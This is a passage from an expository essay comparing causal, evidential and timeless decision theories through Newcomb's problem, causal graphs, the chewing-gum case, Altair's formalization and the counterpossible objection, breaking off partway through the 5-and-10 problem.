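# Timeless decision theory and Spohn's causal case for one-boxing, compared with updateless decision theories

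## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given her beliefs and desires. Its usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Since the 1970s decision theorists have disagreed about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses probabilities that reflect what an act would bring about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which also reflect what the act would be a sign of. The disagreement grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes in which CDT favours taking both and EDT favours taking one.

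The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later presented timeless decision theory (TDT) as an extension of causal reasoning that nevertheless leads to one-boxing (*Timeless Decision Theory*, 2010). The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also argued for one-boxing, but from within CDT itself. Neither claims that a choice can alter the past. Updateless decision theories, which evaluate general rules of conduct instead of single choices, can also lead to one-boxing. All of these positions start from the two standard theories and from causal graphs, a tool for reasoning about causes.

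### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) recounts that Nozick returned to it in 1974 and again in a 1993 book. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives a precise modern version. An agent stands before a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past predictions of this kind were right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

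| | Box B full (predictor expected one-boxing) | Box B empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no percentage and spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. He also specified that box B stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to choose at random. Yudkowsky drops this condition because it makes the payoff depend on how the agent chooses as well as what she chooses. He assumes that the predictor is equally reliable whatever method the agent uses.

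An agent who takes only box B will almost certainly find a million dollars in it, and an agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly leave with $1,000. This is the argument for taking only box B. The argument for taking both relies on dominance. One option dominates another if it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, supports this argument by imagining a friend who knows what is in box B and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether box B is full or empty, so the agent knows the advice before hearing it, and it is odd to reject advice that one knows a better-informed friend would give.

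Readers were split from early on. In 1974 Martin Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's response to the letters that an earlier *Scientific American* column had drawn. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, and the rest thought the conditions impossible or the predictor a contradiction. Many one-boxers took their opponents to be trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick, a two-boxer, thought this too simple, since a convinced two-boxer fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best. (Whether the greater wealth of one-boxers counts against two-boxing is a dispute of its own.)

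### Two formulas for expected utility

Write a for an act, x for an outcome, and u(x) for the utility of that outcome. The two theories then evaluate an act as follows:

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(x | a) × u(x)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(x | do(a)) × u(x)

Both sums run over all outcomes. P(x | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(x and a) divided by P(a). P(x | do(a)) is the probability x would have if the agent performed a while everything outside the act's influence stayed the same. The letters come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 contrasted an act's "value", how good the news of it would be, with its "utility", how well it would bring about the agent's goals. P(x | a) is defined only when P(a) is above zero, so EDT's value for one-boxing is undefined if the agent is already certain that she will two-box.

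Now count each dollar as one unit of utility, and suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. For EDT:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected value than two-boxing, and it would still have the higher value with a far less accurate predictor. The two values are equal at an accuracy of 0.5005, a threshold that many of Gardner's correspondents worked out themselves.

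For CDT, let p be the agent's credence (her degree of belief) that box B is full. Since nothing she does now can influence the contents, p is the same in both lines:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. If the agent is undecided and sets p at 0.5, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she expects to two-box, and so thinks it 99% likely that the predictor left the box empty, the values are $10,000 and $11,000. In that last case, two-boxing has the same value under CDT and EDT, but one-boxing is worth $990,000 under EDT.

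CDT has several formulations besides this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1972 using the probabilities of conditionals such as "if the agent were to do a, then x would occur" in the sum. David Lewis later used hypotheses K about how what the agent cares about depends causally on her acts, and defined the expected utility of a as Σ P(K) × u(K and a). All of these versions favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

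Both camps have to restrict the dominance principle. A student might reason that she will have more fun if she does not study, whether or not she passes her exam, so she should not study. This reasoning fails because studying changes her chance of passing. The states in a dominance argument must therefore be independent of the acts, and the textbook chapter traces the whole dispute to the meaning of "independent". EDT requires probabilistic independence, meaning that learning what the agent does must leave the probability of each state unchanged. Dominance then does not apply to Newcomb's problem, because the agent's choice is evidence about the contents of box B. CDT requires only that the act have no causal influence on the state, so it allows the dominance argument, since the choice cannot affect what is already in the box.

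### Causal graphs, screening off and intervention

A causal graph makes the difference between P(x | a) and P(x | do(a)) exact. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the formalism that Yudkowsky uses, and Greenland and Pearl, in *Causal Diagrams*, describe such graphs as compact summaries of the qualitative assumptions in a causal model. Yudkowsky takes over a small example about a sidewalk:

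```
season --> rain -------> wet sidewalk --> slippery sidewalk
season --> sprinkler --> wet sidewalk
```

Each name stands for a variable, or "node". A name that appears twice is repeated only for ease of drawing, so there is one season and one sidewalk. An arrow stands for direct influence. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents, so rain and sprinkler are the parents of the wet sidewalk. No path of arrows leads from a node back to itself.

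To turn the drawing into numbers, one gives each node a probability for each of its values, conditional on the values of its parents. The probability of a complete state of affairs is then the product of these terms:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

In Yudkowsky's figures, the chance of summer is 25%. In summer, the chance of no rain is 80% and the chance that the sprinkler is running is 30%. Under those conditions the sidewalk has a 99% chance of being wet, and a wet sidewalk has an 80% chance of being slippery. The chance of all five together is the product of these figures, about 4.8%.

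In this graph, the season is a common cause of rain and sprinkler use, so the two are correlated even though neither influences the other. Once the season is known, the sprinkler gives no further information about the rain: P(rain | season, sprinkler) = P(rain | season). Decision theorists say that the season *screens off* the sprinkler from the rain. An intermediate cause can also screen off one variable from another. Once we know how wet the sidewalk is, the season gives no further information about how slippery it is. Knowing a common effect, by contrast, can make its causes correlated. Even among days of the same season, if the sidewalk is wet and the sky is clear, the sprinkler is probably on.

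The product rule depends on the Markov condition, which in practice means that the graph must not omit a common cause. In Yudkowsky's example, someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one slip to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place a confederate rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The two sums are not independent, because a sum of 10 in Mongolia means that the slip shows at least 4, so the sum on Neptune cannot be 4. A graph with only the two local dice would wrongly make the sums independent. Adding a node for the number on the slips, with an arrow to each sum, corrects the graph, although no signal passes between the two places. TDT relies on a similar correction.

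An *intervention* sets a variable directly. Suppose someone pours water on the sidewalk. The wetness no longer depends on rain or the sprinkler, so one deletes the arrows into that node, along with the factor P(wet | rain, sprinkler), and keeps the arrow out of it. The sidewalk becomes slippery exactly as it would after rain, but the probability of rain does not change, so P(rain | do(wet)) = P(rain). Someone who merely *finds* the sidewalk wet should raise her probability of rain, because observing a variable can be evidence about its causes as well as its effects, while intervening on it changes only its effects.

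Yudkowsky draws the causal decision theorist's picture of Newcomb's problem in the same style. The agent's state of mind at 7 a.m. affects the prediction, which affects the contents of box B. It also affects her state of mind at 8 a.m., which affects her act. The early state of mind is thus a common cause of the act and the contents of the box. An agent who follows EDT conditions on her act, which is evidence about her earlier state of mind and so about the box. An agent who follows CDT treats her act as an intervention, so she cuts the arrow into it and keeps the same credence that the box is full. This is why p took the same value in both lines of the CDT calculation.

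### The chewing-gum case

If Newcomb's problem were the only example, EDT might seem the better theory. The usual counterexamples have a medical setting. In Yudkowsky's version, a study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. A second study then finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, which causes abscesses and also a tendency to chew gum. The gum itself protects the throat, and death rates are lower among chewers in both groups:

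| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Yudkowsky gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for abstainers. These cannot be quite right, because no mixture of carriers and non-carriers can put the chewers' rate above 89% or the abstainers' rate below 11%. The example needs an assumption about how common the gene is, so suppose that half the population has it, including 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers.

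Conditioning on the act uses the rate of the gene among people who act that way:

P(death | chew) = 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.8495

P(death | abstain) = 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.11 = 0.154

On these numbers chewers die at a rate of about 85% and abstainers at about 15%, so an agent who wants only to survive and who reasons by EDT leaves the gum alone. An intervention cuts the arrow from gene to chewing. The agent's probability of having the gene then stays at 50% whatever she does:

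P(death | do(chew)) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485

P(death | do(abstain)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

Chewing now carries the lower risk, 48.5% against 55%, and the causal answer looks plainly right. Abstaining would spare the agent bad news about her genes, but it would not change them, and it would leave her throat less protected.

Defenders of EDT reply that an agent's desire to chew gum screens off her choice from the gene. The gene presumably works by making people want to chew gum, so an agent who notices this desire already has the evidence about her gene, and acting on the desire adds none. Chewing then gives her only the favourable evidence about bacteria. Ellery Eells developed this "tickle defence" in 1984 and extended it to agents who cannot observe their own motives, by having them treat a tentative decision as evidence and then reconsider. But Eells concluded that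 the same reasoning leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the defence does little for anyone who wants a theory that recommends both chewing gum and one-boxing.

### Nozick's question

In each of the two cases, a background condition influences both the act and something the agent cares about a great deal, and the act itself adds a smaller benefit. Gibbard and Harper held that the two kinds of case have the same structure and that a rational agent takes the dominant act in both.

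Yudkowsky points to a difference between Newcomb's problem and the gum case that even a follower of CDT should recognize. If she can irrevocably resolve to take one box before the predictor examines her, the resolution will cause the predictor to fill box B, so according to CDT she should make it. A resolution to abstain from gum isn't worth making, because however early or firm it is, it won't change her genes. Causal decision theorists can accept all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes.

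That answer depends on distinguishing three things that people ordinarily call "the choice". An *act* is the physical event of picking up one box or two. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes CDT as a rule about the physical act alone, on which the agent imagines the world as it already is at that moment, changes only the act, and works out what follows. A *decision* is what produces the act, whether one thinks of it as a state of the agent's mind or as the result of a calculation. It can be related to things that the act is not, such as a predictor who has studied how the agent thinks. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do after each observation the agent might make, such as "take only box B if it is opaque, and both boxes if I can see what is in it". A verdict on one of these need not apply to the others, as the rational disposition to perform an irrational act shows.

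In his 1969 essay, Nozick asked one-boxers why it is right to pass up the dominant act in Newcomb's problem, when they agree that an agent should take it in cases like that of the gum, even though the act is evidence of a bad condition. In his 1974 example, a man may have inherited a fatal disease, along with the scholarly leanings associated with its gene, and he gives up graduate school for baseball to make it less likely that he inherited the disease. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and he thought one-boxers had to explain why theirs was any better.

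Nozick did not think the parallel settled the issue. Whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so a two-boxer who relies on the comparison has to explain why Newcomb's problem *seems* less clear. Yudkowsky and Spohn both accept the burden Nozick placed on one-boxers, and both look for the difference between the cases in the decision, not in the act.

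## How timeless decision theory chooses

For Yudkowsky, the decision that matters in Newcomb's problem is the result of a computation. An agent carries out this computation when she deliberates, and her act follows from its result much as the digits on a calculator's screen follow from the sum keyed in. A predictor who works out what she will do must somehow reach the same result. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a short summary that preceded his paper, Yudkowsky (2009) stated the rule: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", including its output wherever else that computation runs.

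A computation in this sense is fully specified, so it has one fixed result no matter who works it out. For example, 678 × 987 is a computation, whereas "multiply by X" is an algorithm, a template whose result varies with its input. Yudkowsky's first claim is that causal graphs need nodes for the results of computations, even when nobody has a decision to make.

### Two calculators

Suppose one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune, and both will multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. An observer has inspected every transistor in both machines and knows they will multiply correctly, but she has not done the calculation herself. Someone she trusts has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of one half.

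She should also give a probability of one half to *both* screens showing 669186, since two sound calculators cannot disagree about a product. A graph that contains only physical events gives a different figure:

```
factory --> calculator in Mongolia --> screen in Mongolia
factory --> calculator on Neptune  --> screen on Neptune
```

The calculators are alike because the same factory built them, which makes the factory a common cause. But the observer already knows the state of each calculator, and that state screens off its display from all earlier causes, including the factory. By the Markov condition, the two displays are then independent. The graph therefore assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both displays showing 669186, and another 0.25 to the calculator in Mongolia showing 669186 while the one on Neptune shows 669168.

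An observer who trusted this graph would bet badly. She would pay 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. Under the graph's probabilities, this ticket is worth $25, but it can never win. She would also refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that wins $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 *or* Neptune shows 669168. Under the same probabilities, this ticket has a 75% chance of winning and is worth about $1.58, but it always wins.

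In the earlier example of the dice and the paper slips, the graph had left out a physical common cause, the number on the slips, and adding it solved the problem. No such cause is available here. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, a paper that first came out in 2013, gives a short proof. Let c be any physical factor that links the two machines, s₁ and s₂ their states, and o₁ and o₂ what they display. If c affects the displays only through the states, then

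P(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂) = Σ P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂) × P(s₁ | c) × P(s₂ | c) × P(c)

where the sum runs over the values of c. The first two factors do not contain c, so they can move outside the sum, and what remains inside adds up to P(s₁, s₂). Dividing both sides by P(s₁, s₂) gives

P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂)

Once the observer knows the states, then, no hidden link between the machines can make the displays correlated.

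Yudkowsky repairs the graph by adding a node for the unknown product, with an arrow to each screen:

```
result of 678 × 987 --> screen in Mongolia
result of 678 × 987 --> screen on Neptune
```

The earlier arrows stay in place. The new node has a 50% chance of each value, and a working calculator shows whichever value the node has. Both screens now show 669186 with probability 0.5, and they differ with probability zero. If the observer learns the product from a pocket calculator, she can infer what both distant screens show, and any remaining doubt concerns faults in the individual machines, such as a transistor struck by radiation. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also describes inferring the product from the screens. If three slightly unreliable calculators multiply 123 by 456, and two show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086, we conclude that the product is probably 56,088 and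 that the third machine has made an error. Our uncertainty about the product behaves just like uncertainty about a hidden common cause.

Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky answers that the same is true of a die that someone has already rolled and hidden in an envelope. The probability measures the observer's ignorance, and she needs such a measure whenever she has to act. Suppose she must choose between being shot if the product is 669186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. She ought to choose the first, because the second kills her 15 times out of 16. Enough choices like this would show that she assigns a 50% probability to the product being 669186. An agent who immediately saw every consequence of her beliefs would not need the extra node, but no real agent can do that.

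Yudkowsky claims only that ignorance about a computation follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as ignorance about a cause, so a graph can represent both. He does not claim that the product exists in a separate realm and acts on the screens from there.

### The diagram for Newcomb's problem

The second addition is that an agent should represent her own decision as the output of a computation. People's decisions have causes, and other people often predict them, but standard causal graphs can make an intervention seem to come from nowhere. Medical researchers allow for the causes of their own decisions when they flip a coin to decide which patients get a drug. Otherwise their choices might depend on how ill each patient looks, which would bias the comparison.

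To make the parallel with the calculators exact, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Andy whose mind runs on a computer, so others can copy it and rerun it with the same result. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They take the copy through the whole experiment, including a recording which says that box B is already full or empty. They put the million in box B if and only if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m. Andy hears the same recording and makes his own choice.

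The physical part of the graph is the causal decision theorist's picture from before. Andy's state at 7 a.m. influences what the copy does, which settles the contents of box B, and it also influences what Andy does at 8 a.m. Now suppose that an observer knows Andy's 7 a.m. state in full detail but has not worked out where it leads. The physical graph makes the two choices independent for her, as it did with the two screens, although she is sure that they will match. She therefore adds a *computation node* for the unknown output of Andy's deliberation and draws an arrow from it to each place where the deliberation runs:

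```
Andy's state at 7 a.m. --> copy's choice --> contents of box B --> payoff
Andy's state at 7 a.m. --> Andy's act at 8 a.m. --> payoff

output of Andy's computation --> copy's choice
output of Andy's computation --> Andy's act at 8 a.m.
```

This is a timeless decision diagram, and it has no arrow from Andy's act to the copy or the box. An observer who thinks Andy is 60% likely to take one box should also think the box is 60% likely to be full. Andy can use the same diagram and figures to make a rough guess about himself.

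An agent who follows CDT cannot do this, in Yudkowsky's view, because he uses one graph for himself and another for everyone else. Bob, a causal decision theorist, watches a thousand games. Whenever a player takes only box B, Bob correctly expects it to contain a million dollars. On his own turn, he cuts the arrow into his act and treats the contents of the box as unrelated to it. This can cost him money. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob estimates a 63% chance that it is full now. He can press a third button, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if box B is full. Bob values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215 and presses the button. He loses $100, because the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left box B empty. A causal decision theorist who knows beforehand what he will do avoids this mistake, since he expects an empty box.

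Yudkowsky acknowledges that the diagram does not settle which boxes to take. Someone could accept every arrow in it and still evaluate Andy's options by intervening on the act at 8 a.m. This means imagining that Andy takes one box while his copy takes two, although both carry out the same computation. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that two working calculators give different answers to the same multiplication. He has the causal decision theorist reply that the proper test of an act is what would follow if some outside force, unknown to the predictor, pressed the button. Under that test, taking two boxes pays more. The reply has some weight, because an intervention always breaks the mechanism that normally sets a variable. Pouring water on a sidewalk, for example, breaks the usual connection between rain and the sidewalk being wet, and nobody objects to that.

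The calculator argument therefore supports a claim about belief, that Andy needs the computation node to predict correctly. Showing that he should intervene at that node takes a further argument. Yudkowsky argues that Andy is choosing what to decide, and that an outside force that presses a button for him has not decided anything. When Andy decides, both runs produce the same result.

### The decision rule

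Let C be the output of the agent's computation and s what she knows about the starting state of that computation. In the notation used for the other two theories, TDT evaluates an option as follows:

TDT: T(a) = Σ P(x | do(C = a), s) × u(x)

The agent calculates T(a) for every option a and outputs the option with the highest value. The formula for T(a) differs from the CDT and EDT formulas only in its probability term.

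*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* breaks the procedure into three parts. The agent draws a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. She then conditions, in the ordinary way, on what she knows about her state at the start of deliberation, such as her desires and her understanding of the problem. Yudkowsky's own formula conditions on the "rest of universe", and in some harder problems it matters how much of what the agent has observed is included in that. Finally, she intervenes on the computation node, setting it to each option in turn. The arrows out of that node stay in place, so every physical run of the computation takes the matching value. She does not intervene on the act, which follows from the output like everything else below the node.

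The formula refers to itself, because C is the output of the computation that evaluates the formula. Yudkowsky suggests building in this self-reference with the technique that the logician Kurt Gödel used to construct self-referring sentences. This does not cause an endless regress, because the agent *supposes* an output and works out what would follow, without having to rerun her whole deliberation inside itself to find out what the output is.

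Andy's copy is perfect, so if C is "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill box B, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If C is "two boxes", box B is empty and he gets $1,000. Andy therefore takes one box.

The predictor in the standard problem is right only 99% of the time. The problem doesn't state that she copies anyone, and she may not need to. As a schoolboy, the mathematician Gauss is supposed to have found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one, and a predictor might similarly work out an agent's decision without reproducing every step of the agent's reasoning. Or she might run many rough models of the agent. In Yudkowsky's example, she simulates Andy in a million rooms, each with walls of a slightly different colour and none of them the green of his actual room. If 999 out of every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, she can be about 99.9% confident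 that the real one will too, since he would not base his decision on wall colour.

For an imperfect predictor, Yudkowsky draws an arrow with a conditional probability from the computation node to the prediction. The arrow points this way because changing how Andy decides would change what a competent predictor expects, but changing the predictor's model would not change how Andy decides. If the predictor is 99% accurate for either choice, box B has a 99% chance of being full when C is set to "one box" and a 1% chance when C is set to "two boxes". The expected values are then $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as EDT's.

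TDT recommends one box by a margin of $979,000. CDT can use the same diagram with the same probabilities, but it recommends both boxes because it intervenes on the act instead of the computation's output. Let q be the agent's credence that her computation will output "one box". The probability that box B is full is then 0.99 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q), or 0.01 + 0.98q. Intervening on the act doesn't change this probability, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. The two cases worked out for CDT earlier are q = 0.5, where box B has a 50% chance of being full, and q = 0, where it has a 1% chance.

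An agent may also be unsure whether the predictor's method has anything to do with her reasoning. Yudkowsky handles this with a further variable that says which method the predictor uses. Let g be the probability that the method yields the same result as the agent's computation. Otherwise, suppose, box B is full with some probability b, whatever she decides. Then:

T(one box) = (g + (1 − g) × b) × $1,000,000

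T(two boxes) = (1 − g) × b × $1,000,000 + $1,000

With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever g × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means g is above 0.001. Yudkowsky asks only for a "significant" probability. If b is 0.5, the 0.001 threshold corresponds to a predictor who is right 50.05% of the time, the same threshold that EDT gives.

### How this differs from conditioning on the act

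TDT and EDT give the same dollar figures in the 99% case, but TDT intervenes on the output of the agent's computation, while EDT conditions on the act. No arrow leads into the computation node in these diagrams, so learning its value has the same effect on everything else as setting it by hand. An agent who conditioned on her output would therefore get the same figures as one who intervened on it. Conditioning on the act can give different figures, because an act can have causes besides the result of the agent's reasoning, and learning about the act is evidence about all of them.

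In the chewing-gum case, EDT advises against chewing because the act is evidence of the harmful gene. Suppose that the gene gives people a desire for gum but does not otherwise influence what they conclude. A TDT agent has already conditioned on her desires as part of her starting state, which may well have changed her probability of having the gene. That probability does not change again when she supposes that her computation outputs "chew", so she chews, as CDT recommends.

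The tickle defence of EDT relied on a similar idea, but Eells thought that it would also lead the agent to take both boxes. The calculators show how TDT avoids that result. An observer who knows a calculator's complete starting state has screened off every earlier physical cause, but is still unsure of the product, and so of what the other calculator displays. Likewise, an agent who knows her own starting state has screened off her genes, but does not yet know what she will conclude. TDT's answer to Nozick's question is that a good prediction depends on that conclusion, whereas a gene of this kind affects her starting state, which she already knows.

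The answer relies on the assumptions that the gene does not affect the result of the reasoning in some other way and that the agent can tell which things depend on her output.

### Determining the prediction without changing it

In the timeless diagram, all the physical arrows run forward in time, from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to the copy, from the copy to the box, and from the box to the payoff. No arrow runs from the act at 8 a.m. to anything earlier, so the diagram contains no backward causation. The prediction and the act match because both depend on the output of one computation, which has no date. The copy reaches that output before Andy does, just as one calculator might show a product an hour before the other, without the later display changing the earlier one.

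Yudkowsky defends this view with a variant of Newcomb's problem from Gardner's 1974 column. Box B is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a very large whole number on it. The agent gets the million if the number is prime, but she cannot tell whether it is. The predictor chose a prime if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B. Gardner pointed out that no act of will can turn a prime number into a composite one. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that no one can change her own decision either. To change normally means to be one way at one time and another way later, as when an egg is whole at seven and broken at eight. The output of a computation does not change in this sense, and neither does the future, or a decision that follows from the agent's starting state.

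Yudkowsky holds that deciding has a point even if the future is fixed, because people's decisions are part of what fixes it. He traces the opposite view to a misleading picture of history as a finished painting, in which a different choice would be a single new dab of paint that left the rest of the canvas as it was. But events depend on one another, so if Andy's computation had a different output, the things that follow from it would be different too. Yudkowsky therefore proposes saying that agents *determine* outcomes, rather than that they *change* them. The word "timeless" fits this way of thinking because the agent asks which history goes with each output she might give, rather than what can still be altered at a particular moment. That history includes a prediction made yesterday as well as a payment made tomorrow.

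This removes the charge of backward causation, but only by relying on a kind of dependence that is not ordinary causation. An experimenter could in principle interfere with the processes that the diagram's physical arrows describe, but not with the computation node, because nobody can make 678 × 987 equal 669168. What it means to suppose that a fixed computation has another output is a separate question. A two-boxer can grant that the prediction depends on the output in Yudkowsky's sense and still deny that a rational agent should base her choice on that dependence.

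### Altair's shorter version

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper describes its decision procedure mostly in words. Alex Altair wrote a more formal account as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published Yudkowsky's paper under its former name, the Singularity Institute. MIRI (2013) announced Altair's paper that April and described it as more succinct and precise than Yudkowsky's, but still recommended the longer paper to anyone who wanted to develop the theory.

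Altair gives all three theories the formula stated earlier for EDT, which uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The theories differ only in what they do to the causal graph before probabilities are read from it.

| Theory | Change to the graph | Node that stands for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | None | The act |
| CDT | Cut the arrows into the act | The act |
| TDT | Add computation nodes, then cut any arrows into the agent's own | The output of the agent's computation |

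On this account, TDT is CDT with two extra steps at the start. The agent first connects all the physical runs of a computation to a single node for its result, then recognizes the output of her own decision procedure as one such result. After that, she proceeds exactly as a causal decision theorist would. A critic who accepts CDT's arithmetic can therefore dispute only the two added steps.

Altair also describes how the steps would work in a large graph. The agent goes through the nodes and marks those that are results of calculations. She groups the marked nodes by calculation and gives each group a new parent node for the abstract result. One of these new nodes is the output of her own decision procedure in the present situation, and she treats it as the decision.

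Altair's brief recipe omits a separate step for conditioning on the agent's starting state, and TDT's treatment of the gum case depends largely on that step.

 The paper also leaves Newcomb's problem itself to Yudkowsky and works through other cases.

### What the 2010 paper leaves unfinished

Yudkowsky postpones the formal statement of his algorithm, and the paper ends without it. He wanted to add steps related to "ratifiability", the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea that a choice should still look best assuming one has made it. The core of the procedure is nonetheless clear enough to apply to Newcomb's problem.

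He also gives no method for assigning probabilities to the results of computations, and suggests that for now one can "ask a human mathematician". The lack of a method does little harm in Newcomb's problem, because the agent sets her own output directly and needs no prior probability for it. It matters more when her payoff depends on other computations that she has not carried out.

The treatment of imperfect prediction is provisional too, and Yudkowsky calls it "somewhat ad-hoc". Causal graphs are good at representing chains of physical causes, where knowing an early link still leaves the later ones uncertain. But if A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, someone who knows A and can follow the proof has no uncertainty left about D. Causal graphs are therefore an awkward way to represent partial knowledge of a proof, and a predictor's rough model of an agent involves both physical causes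 and logical implications.

The largest gap concerns the computation nodes. To use a timeless diagram, an agent must first find out which processes in the world run the same computation as she does, and the paper offers only partial guidance on this. Yudkowsky lets two computations share a node if they provably give the same output, even when their steps differ, as Gauss's short cut and the long addition do. This rule covers perfect prediction, but it doesn't settle how similar two people's reasoning must be to share a node, or which differences in their circumstances an agent may ignore, as the predictor ignored the colour of Andy's walls. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists further cases, such as computations that are only uncertainly correlated and computations that reason about others in general terms without simulating them, but gives no method for handling them. Altair concedes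 that placing the nodes and choosing their conditional probabilities is "not yet an algorithmic process". Even in the calculator example, the agent must judge what each machine computes, since one with a faulty carry mechanism may look like a multiplier but compute something else.

Yudkowsky replies that CDT has the same problem. Its defenders also take the relevant causal facts as given, and in philosophers' puzzles those facts are part of the story. This reply is reasonable when the story describes the mechanism, as it does for Andy and his copy. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, we are told only that the predictor has been right 99% of the time. If she predicts by modelling how people reason, the arrow from the computation node to the prediction belongs in the graph, and TDT recommends taking one box. She might instead rely on some bodily trait that merely tends to go with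 one-boxing. In that case the arrow may not belong in the graph, and without it the same 99% record would give a TDT agent no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

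## What it means for a computation to have a different output

Andy's computation, like 678 × 987, has exactly one result. Under the TDT rule, he supposes first that the result is "one box" and then that it is "two boxes", and compares what follows. If he is going to take one box, the second supposition is false in the same way as 678 × 987 = 669168. CDT does not require such suppositions, because it is logically possible for his hand to reach for both boxes. FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed from TDT in 2017, also requires them, so objections to either theory on this point apply to both.

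Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

### The argument from contradiction

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis that favours one-boxing, concludes from this drawback that FDT cannot be the ideal theory of choice. Applied to Andy, the argument runs as follows:

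1. Andy's decision procedure is deterministic, so logic allows it only one output on a given input.
2. To compare two outputs, Andy must suppose at least one that logic rules out.
3. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction.
4. The consequences of an output are whatever follows logically from supposing it.
5. Every outcome is therefore a consequence of the output that Andy does not give.

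The third premise is a standard result. Suppose that Andy's output both is and is not "one box". Since it is "one box", either it is "one box" or box B holds ten million dollars. But it is not "one box", so box B holds ten million dollars. The same steps would prove any other claim, including that box B is empty. Andy could thus "prove" that two-boxing pays better than anything else, and TDT would recommend two-boxing, although the argument began by assuming that TDT recommends one-boxing.

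Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a prediction "subjunctively depends" on the output of the agent's decision function, but they give no strict definition of this relation. Barnett gives a definition under which the logical consequences of the output also depend on the output. A defender of TDT can accept the first three premises and look for a kind of consequence narrower than logical consequence.

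### Choosing between $5 and $10

Barnett's argument is a variant of the "5 and 10 problem", which shows what can happen to an agent that accepts the fourth premise. In this problem, an agent that knows its own source code may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Let S be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." The agent's program searches all the proofs of ordinary arithmetic, which can encode statements about programs. If it finds a proof of S, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

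This looks like a sensible program, since S seems an excellent reason to take the smaller bill. But the agent can reason about the program as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The program will find it, and the agent will take the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
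4. So if S has a proof, S is true, and arithmetic can prove this.

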